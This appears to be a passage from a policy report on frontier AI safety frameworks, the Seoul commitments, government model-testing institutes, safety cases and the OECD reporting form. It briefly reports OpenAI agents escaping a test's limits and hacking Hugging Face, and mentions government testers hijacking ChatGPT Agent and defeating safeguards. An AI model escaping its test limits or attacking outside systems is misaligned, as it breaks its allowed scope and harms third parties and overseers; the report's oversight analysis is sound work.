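The commitments seem to have influenced what the frameworks contain as well as when companies published them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, weight security, how often the company tests and when it would halt. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, 11 cover weight security, and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven describe how the company will draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which testers can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

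The table shows how many of METR's nine elements each framework includes and whether it has conditions for halting release and development. The last column gives each framework's score from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI.

| Company | Elements (of 9) | Would halt release | Would halt development | SaferAI score |
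|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | No | No | 8% |

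The Seoul text required companies to say that they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. Only six of the 20 signatories have published a framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment, according to METR's reading. All 12 frameworks, however, include provisions for revising them.

The frameworks also measure similar dangers in different ways. For chemical and biological weapons, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training. OpenAI's threshold also concerns novices, but it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Honest testers could therefore find that the same model had crossed one company's threshold but not another's.

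Cohere's framework is the outlier, covering malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replication because it considers the research on them immature. That view of the research may be defensible, but the exclusion is hard to reconcile with a promise to publish a framework focused on severe risks.

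### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, making 780 judgements in all. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores zero on a criterion it does not mention, 50 per cent if it gives decent detail with important gaps, and 100 per cent if nothing is missing. Phrases like "we may consider" earn less than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

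The median score was 18 per cent. This is less bad than it sounds, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. A fairer standard is their "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 51 per cent, almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

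The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, where the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, for example, although other industries have long known how to do it. For analysing risk, the ceiling is only 28 per cent, and OpenAI already reaches it, so companies have almost nothing to copy. No company scored even 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Almost none described how it would find kinds of danger not already on its list.

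The table also shows that a checklist of elements is a poor guide to a framework's score. Six frameworks include all nine of METR's elements, but their scores range from 18 to 34 per cent. Microsoft and Amazon both score 18 per cent, although Microsoft's framework includes one more element.

These scores also have limits. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They gave credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold that is far too high. Rankings also depend on which documents count. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here because its framework makes firmer promises, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other documents, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The researchers' scores, like Wang and colleagues', are based on published documents and cannot show what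 happens inside a company.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 was a public test of the Seoul commitments. TIME's reporting and *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, together set out the sequence of events.

Google released the model on 25 March and soon opened it to all free users, advertising that it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety tests. On 3 April, a Google product head told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card (a document describing a model and its testing) when the model went into full production. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the omission also appeared to breach Google's White House commitment to publish reports on major releases.

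The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety and did not mention outside testers. On 28 April, Google added 17 pages of test results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The new pages mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google declined to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models, was among them.

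On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. Their letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It relies mainly on the paragraph about explaining how outsiders are involved. It also argues that a model is deployed once anyone can use it, whatever the company calls the release.

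Google denied any breach. It said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). It also named three outside groups to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and conceded that the UK institute had received the model only after its release.

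Google seems to have clearly breached the purpose of the commitments and arguably their wording. The case on testing before release is weak, because Google said that it had run its own tests, and the text requires it to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The case on disclosure is stronger, because for months Google would not give information that the last paragraph of the commitments plainly covers. But that paragraph has no deadline, so Google could say that it complied in August. The paragraph also arguably requires only a general account of how outsiders are involved, not a list of names for each model.

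In their letter, the parliamentarians demanded three things the drafters had left out: a definition of deployment, a timetable for publishing test reports, and the names of the testers for every release, with dates.

Other companies exploited these gaps too. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". That may have been correct, since the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By late August, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the campaign had picked Google, whose DeepMind headquarters are in London, because it was nearby.

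### What the British government did

The British government was unusually well placed to settle the matter because it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and announced the commitments, and its institute knew when the model had arrived.

In early July 2025, a member of parliament asked the technology secretary for an assessment of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark gave no assessment in her reply, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in continuing discussions with developers. She also welcomed a new framework from Google that gave priority to the risk of deception by AI models. The government was also asked what it was doing to make sure that all signatories kept their word. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial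 Intelligence* (2025), repeats Clark's sentences without the part about Google.

The government may have pressed Google in private, and there are reasons to keep such conversations quiet, since a testing body that relies on companies' goodwill does not want to embarrass them. But outsiders could not tell private pressure from inaction. Establishing when the institute got the model took five months and a letter from 60 parliamentarians, although the government had known the date all along.

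The government has kept to this line. In another question in January 2026, the minister was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their models, as Google had with its next model, Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, citing commercial and security sensitivities. If Google did change its practice after the dispute, that would be weak evidence that public embarrassment works, since Google may have planned the access anyway.

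Over the same period, a law became less likely. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary later that year, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME notes that by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI as it sought to align itself with the Trump administration.

### A promise that its author can rewrite

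Google's dispute was over a fixed text, but most of what companies have promised since Seoul is in their own frameworks, which they can change whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. Five of them date from February 2026 or later.

Some revision is good, because a threshold written for the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026, and a company that discovers a new danger ought to add it to its framework. The framework that the British minister welcomed shows that a new document can cover more risks than the old one. If companies could never change their frameworks, they would also have good reason to make them even vaguer.

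But revision can weaken a promise just when it would begin to constrain the company. Stelling and colleagues describe the clearest case. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results in cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, released in August, omitted them. This broke no rule in the final framework, and the earlier version was only a draft. Still, someone who compared Grok 4 only with the final text would have found no breach to report.

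Anthropic's case is more important because its framework had the highest score. Version 2.2, from May 2025, had conditions for halting both release and development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0, from February 2026, and to restore the credibility of its promises. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its wording is not neutral, but the index also praises Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credits it with a commitment to third-party audits. The framework therefore weakened on one of the most important points while remaining better than most of its rivals' on others.

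It is unclear whether a change like this would breach the Seoul commitments. Anthropic could point to the clause that allows approaches to evolve, which covers all eight paragraphs. A critic could reply that the clause only lets a company change how it meets its commitments, and that one of those commitments is not to develop an uncontrollable model. The critic's reading seems better to the extent that Anthropic's would commit companies only to publishing their reasons. But no court or official is responsible for deciding between the two readings.

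Other companies have less need to rewrite their frameworks, because the wording already leaves the decision to them. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, the company withholds a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Google DeepMind's framework uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together without any company violating its own framework.

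If a company weakens its safety framework, a monitor that checks conduct only against the current version will record perfect compliance. The monitor would need to keep every version, compare each one with the previous version and with the fixed Seoul text, and check when each change was made. Removing a threshold a month after a model crosses it is more suspicious than removing it a year before.

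In the Seoul text, companies promised to publish their reasons for any change, and a monitor can check whether they do. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. A public body could ask for such a log without any new law. METR already keeps old versions of company policies available, but it has no power to demand an explanation.

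### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

The Seoul commitments were due at the Paris summit of February 2025, which made the summit the natural occasion to review them company by company. The British government added new signatories to its list three days before the summit opened (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), but the Midas Project published the grades for how companies had done. Britain then declined to sign the summit's main declaration because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, as the minister Twycross (2025) later explained to a fellow peer.

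The following summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced new promises from companies. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two of them. Companies would share anonymised information about how people use AI and improve the testing of models in different languages and settings. These promises could be useful, but they don't cover thresholds, halting or safety frameworks, and IAPS calls them a retreat from Seoul. The governments' declaration omitted frontier AI, while company executives there predicted human-level systems within a few years.

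Nobody repealed the Seoul commitments, and Google still claimed to honour them in August 2025. Later summits seem to have neither renewed them nor reviewed who had kept them. The newer promises may also give the impression that the old ones are being dealt with. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the two New Delhi promises "safety commitments", though that term overstates what a promise to publish usage data does for safety.

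*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford review by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), finds that the summits have grown in scale and in the number of countries taking part. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. That is two years after the companies' safety frameworks were due.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the British Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether the government still believed that voluntary commitments were sufficient, or was considering a law.

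## Government testing of AI models by agreement

Two government bodies, a British institute and a smaller centre in the US Commerce Department, test frontier models by agreement with their developers. Both ask companies for models before release, although the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only afterwards. They look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Testers can learn things from a model that they couldn't learn from the company's documents, but only if the company gives them access.

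### The two institutes

Both bodies date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Earlier names | AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, until June 2025, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
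| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

CAISSI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and fired one CAISSI director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now fills in. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

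AISI is better resourced. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and the latest British Budget added £500 million for cyber defence, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not break that sum down, so AISI's share could be small. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the science department, so it answers to a minister and lacks a regulator's independence.

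The agreements contain little of substance, as far as outsiders can tell. In 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the British institute their most advanced models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with the American institute both before and after release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) points out that the full American agreements were never published. The announcement did not define what kind of finding would call for action, or mention any consequence for a company that ignored one. In January 2026, the British government refused to say which companies' new models AISI could test, so there is no complete public list of current agreements. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop supplying models, so both were evidently still doing so.

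### How a test works

A test starts when the company gives the institute access to the unreleased model. How much the test can reveal depends heavily on what else the company provides. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. If testers have only the public version and it refuses a request, they may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has been trained not to show it.

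No public rule sets how early AISI gets access to a model. The American government set out a timetable in an executive order of 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes the order as a reversal for an administration that had kept its distance from AI regulation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies run classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that offered three days would apparently still be cooperating.

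The two governments also test for different things. The American framework, which officials completed in August, covers cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CAISSI's work is broader. In October its partner Scale AI, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). AISI has studied biology, hacking and political persuasion, among other subjects. Other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. This helps harmonise testing, because institutes with the same software can repeat each other's work.

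The company normally sees the test results, and other governments may too. The British institute shared results with its American counterpart in the summer of 2024. The public sees much less than it used to. CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the American testing framework was still secret a month after its completion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would worry the government or whether any model has produced it.

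Neither institute can delay a release, and the June order gives the American government no authority to approve or block one (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). But Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A developer that depends on the government for contracts, export permissions and goodwill may not feel free to decline, even though the order makes participation voluntary.

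### What the tests have found

The two institutes published joint reports on two models in late 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the American team's hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 per cent of the problems, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The testers also found that they could routinely get round the Claude model's safeguards. Both reports came out after the companies had released the models, and neither gave a pass or fail. Legislators can use the reports to see how far the models had advanced, but the decision about release remained with the companies.

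Tests of safeguards have had clearer effects. In September 2025, OpenAI and the American centre both described a test of ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought harmless. In about half of their attempts, the testers took over the computer the agent was using by combining these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a general method of defeating them.

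These are real improvements, and the ChatGPT Agent case is especially persuasive because the company's own engineers had looked at the flaws and dismissed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, though the figure comes from the annual report of AISI's own department. Flaws like these are also the kind of finding companies are happiest to receive. A company wants to fix a flaw that would let criminals impersonate its customers, and it loses little by announcing the fix. It would be much less happy to hear that it should delay a launch by two months while a rival goes ahead.

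### The access promised in 2023

Within months, companies faced complaints that they were not giving the promised access. By June 2024, according to Haven, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their promise to Britain. OpenAI had shared models that were already public, but it was unclear whether the company had shared any before launch.

The companies' replies were mostly about practicality. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2024 that he supported such testing by the American institute. The difficulties Haven lists include protecting a very valuable model from theft while sharing it, and fitting tests of unknown length into a launch schedule. The number of institutes makes this harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten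 other countries, and a company could reasonably object to giving all of them an unreleased model.

The joint test of o1 shows that OpenAI gave both institutes early access by the end of 2024. Google, which had been one of the first to cooperate, later gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. The complaint was partly right, but no company refused outright. Access varied from model to model because the promise apparently did not specify which models it covered or how many days counted as early. Read literally, it allowed a company to hand over a model the evening before launch.

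### Seventeen days in 2026

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own tests. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

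British testers could presumably still use the new models as customers, but without the special access that makes government testing worthwhile. The White House reversed its decision after 17 days. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain and reported that ministers were preparing to push for international regulation. Two days after the reversal, Conner still found it unclear whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

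Earlier disputes over access turned on whether companies were willing to grant it. In this case, there is no sign that either company wanted to withdraw from its arrangement with Britain. Their own government made a request, and Britain could not offer or threaten anything that outweighed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on its privileged access. They suggest that it put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as helping private testing firms meet a common standard.

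AISI can already test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. It found that recent ones from China were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. But by the time AISI can download such a model, so can everyone else, and its developer cannot recall it.

### Testing a model and checking a promise

Suppose AISI finds that a model has crossed its developer's own threshold for help with biological weapons. To know whether the company kept its Seoul promise, AISI would also need to know whether the company ran its own test, what that test showed, which safeguards it added and why it thought them adequate. Most of this is in the company's records, and even long study of the model might not reveal it.

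Neither AISI nor CAISSI publicly reports whether companies have kept their commitments. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The White House asked companies for a voluntary safety pact in September 2026, but by November it had not said how it would monitor the pact.

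Still, the institutes could check some promises with little effort. AISI can easily tell whether and when a company has given it a model. It can also compare what a company says about a safeguard with its own attempts to defeat that safeguard. In the toy inequality, p is already close to 1 for these promises, but L is small because a company loses very little from a breach that AISI notices and keeps to itself.

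### What an institute gives up for access

An institute that criticises a company in public may get the company's next model late or not at all. Nobody has shown that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was frank about the model's safeguards. But the British government's silence over Gemini is what one would expect from a body that needs the company's cooperation again in a few months. The American centre has been blunter about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer it did not depend on for access because anyone can download its models' weights. It published a harsh assessment of those models in September 2025. Rivalry with China probably explains some of the tone, so the contrast only suggests that institutes are less critical of companies they depend on.

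The pressure can come from politicians as well as companies. ABC News reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to have legal powers. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" and acknowledges that voluntary cooperation made it possible. But it observes that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide what risks are acceptable.

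The case against compulsion is that it may lower the quality of what companies hand over. Haven distinguishes between companies merely submitting models and companies continuing to talk to the testers, which takes more resources from both sides but produces more thorough assessments. A statute can easily require companies to submit models, but it is harder to compel an engineer to mention that a filter has been behaving strangely. A company that fears a penalty also has good reason to route every answer through its lawyers. OpenAI's prototypes and unprotected models were useful to AISI partly because the company was trying to help.

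A British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. Parliament could presumably make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the White House then asked an American company to withhold the model, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments, and might launch later in Britain or not at all.

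Governments could ease the tension by separating the body that tests by agreement from those that judge or punish. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related complaint about the American order, under which the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres review the assessments, because they have the expertise and take no money from developers. Private testing firms, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support, would help less if developers paid them, because they would then depend on developers' goodwill for income instead of access.

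AISI could remove some of the suspicion without a new law by publishing when it received each major model and what kind of access it had. Once a model is on sale, commercial sensitivity is a weak reason to withhold this information, and an attacker would learn nothing from the date. Companies might dislike the practice, but those that share their models early would benefit from it.

### Safety cases

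A safety case could help with the missing records. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could do the same. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker.

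A safety case consists of objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues give a purely illustrative example. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence is capability tests, reports from outside attackers and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release. The scope covers a year of such improvements and a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

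No test could directly confirm a number like one in ten million. Even if disasters happened at exactly that rate, there would be a 95 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500,000 years. It would take about 30 million years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that the true rate was lower. A reviewer therefore has to judge the reasoning, for instance whether the listed abilities are the only routes to catastrophe and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw those abilities out.

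A safety case covers a single model, unlike the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer could use a safety case to document that it followed its framework, but would also have to explain why following the framework makes the model safe enough. That explanation would expose a threshold the company had set too high. The safety case would also give an institute a dated statement of what the company believed at release, which a monitor could later compare with what happened.

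Governments could ask companies for safety cases now, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. The British prime minister has already asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, which is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. Britain could easily ask for a safety case with each major model, either as part of the prime minister's approach to companies or in AISI's proposals.

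Besides the document, the reviewer would need the underlying test results, access to the model to repeat the important tests, and enough time before release for its objections to matter. It would also need staff expert enough to notice what the developer left out, and some protection if its findings displease the developer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that methods for writing safety cases are immature, and that nobody yet knows how to show that far more dangerous systems are safe. They also report critics' worry that safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in older industries, although most practitioners think they do.

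A weak reviewer could make matters worse by lending a government's name to a safety case it had not really tested. AISI probably has the staff to review a few safety cases a year in the areas it knows best. CAISI would struggle to review them for every leading American developer on its present budget.

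## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting form

By 2025, the largest AI developers had made overlapping promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit, and some had also agreed to let governments test their models. A company that hired outsiders to attack a new model could cite the same exercise under all of these arrangements, but each was worded differently, and companies had no standard way to report what they had done. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, tried to create one.

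G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), ministers adopted a set of documents that December, including a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, among them finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-made content and helping to write technical standards. In March 2024, the G7 promised to develop a way to monitor who follows the code, with help from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD piloted a reporting form that summer and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

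### What the form covers and what the OECD checks

The original form has 39 questions in seven sections. The first two cover finding and managing risks and keeping systems secure, and the third covers what the organisation publishes about its systems. The other four cover governance and incidents, marking AI-made content, safety research, and wider benefits such as education. Some questions need only a yes or no, but many are open, with no length limit. The OECD estimates in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the whole form takes three to four hours.

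Almost any organisation that develops or uses AI may submit a report, because the OECD defines an advanced AI system as any machine that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. The main restriction is that an organisation's home country must belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations cannot report. One is the United Arab Emirates, home to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both signed the Seoul commitments.

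Before publishing a report, OECD staff check that the organisation is from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The staff do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate.

The OECD has a penalty available, which the White House and Seoul commitments lacked. It can remove an organisation from its public list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report, or going more than a year without submitting a new one. But the OECD would normally notice only a late report. A journalist, rival or whistleblower would have to find the other problems, and the OECD would then have to decide to act.

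### Who answered

In May 2026, the OECD replaced the original form with a more structured one, version 2.0. The table compares the two rounds of reports, using the list on the OECD's website. The 2026 figures run to late November.

| Home country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

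Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports, 18 of which came from organisations with at least 250 employees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported, as did telephone companies, IT firms, consultants and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The school's report takes up 14 pages in the appendix that Bogen and colleagues compiled, compared with 10 for Anthropic's.

Host governments seem to be good at recruiting organisations to report. More first-round reports came from Japan, which started the process, than from any other country. French organisations submitted none in the first round and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. No organisation from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has reported in either round.

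Some organisations that helped to design the form have never filled it in. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 contributors to the design, including Meta and Mistral, which do not appear in either reporting round.

Organisations have also been slow to report as promised. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. By late November, only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list. Those without one included Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next analysis, but the pledge had no firm deadline, so it would be fairer to call these organisations late than to say they broke their pledge.

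Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had also not filed again more than a year after their last reports. Under the OECD's rule, that is enough to remove them from the list of participants. Their old reports were still online.

### One question, two answers

Question 1c in the original form asks how the organisation tests, for example by red-teaming, whether a system is ready to move beyond development. A frontier developer and a telephone company gave very different answers.

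OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes attacks on its models by people and automated systems before release. For example, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. It also says that the American and British institutes and two independent groups, METR and Apollo, have tested its models.

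KDDI is a Japanese telecoms operator with a subsidiary that develops AI models. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company says that internal auditors conduct interviews about each planned AI system, using a checklist of risks. It also consults an advisory board of outside experts when needed.

In answer to the same question, OpenAI describes people trying to break an existing model, while KDDI describes people asking questions about a system at the planning stage. KDDI says elsewhere that it tests systems in an isolated environment before commercial use, but it doesn't say what those tests look for. Its approach may be reasonable for a company that mostly puts AI into telephone services, but a customer choosing between suppliers would want to know about the difference, and might never have found out without a common question.

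The form also gets companies to admit what they have not done. KDDI states that it has no programme to reward people who report risks and has not yet put watermarking into use. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, they could not interpret a company's silence. The form makes it harder for companies to stay silent because they have to answer every question.

Neither answer to question 1c specifies what test result would stop a launch. In another answer, OpenAI points to its safety framework, which leaves that judgement to the company. OpenAI's answer on testing gives the number of testers and languages but refers readers to separate documents for what the testers found.

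A reader also cannot tell whether an answer is complete. According to the whistleblower account that Transformer cited, OpenAI rushed through GPT-4o's internal safety tests in a week. OpenAI's answer could still be accurate, since outsiders may have had months with early versions while the company's own final checks took days. But anyone judging how carefully OpenAI tested the model would want to know about both the external and the internal testing, and the OECD's process could collect only what OpenAI chose to report.

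Other answers contain almost nothing to compare. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the whole answer to question 1c is a reference to a section of the company's website. Anthropic answers most of the form the same way. The website may well be informative, but Anthropic can change it at any time, so someone who follows the reference in 2027 may read something quite different from what Anthropic was reporting in 2025. The OECD checks only that the links work.

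### What the reports add up to

The OECD published an analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, finds that larger technology firms have more advanced ways of evaluating risk and pay more attention to dangers to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations disclose when they use AI, but technical marks such as watermarks remain rare outside pilots at the larger firms. The OECD also acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare.

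Bogen and colleagues are more critical, finding that most answers were too general to verify and did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Thirteen of the 24 reports covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. A customer might therefore have to compare one supplier's general policy with another's account of a single product.

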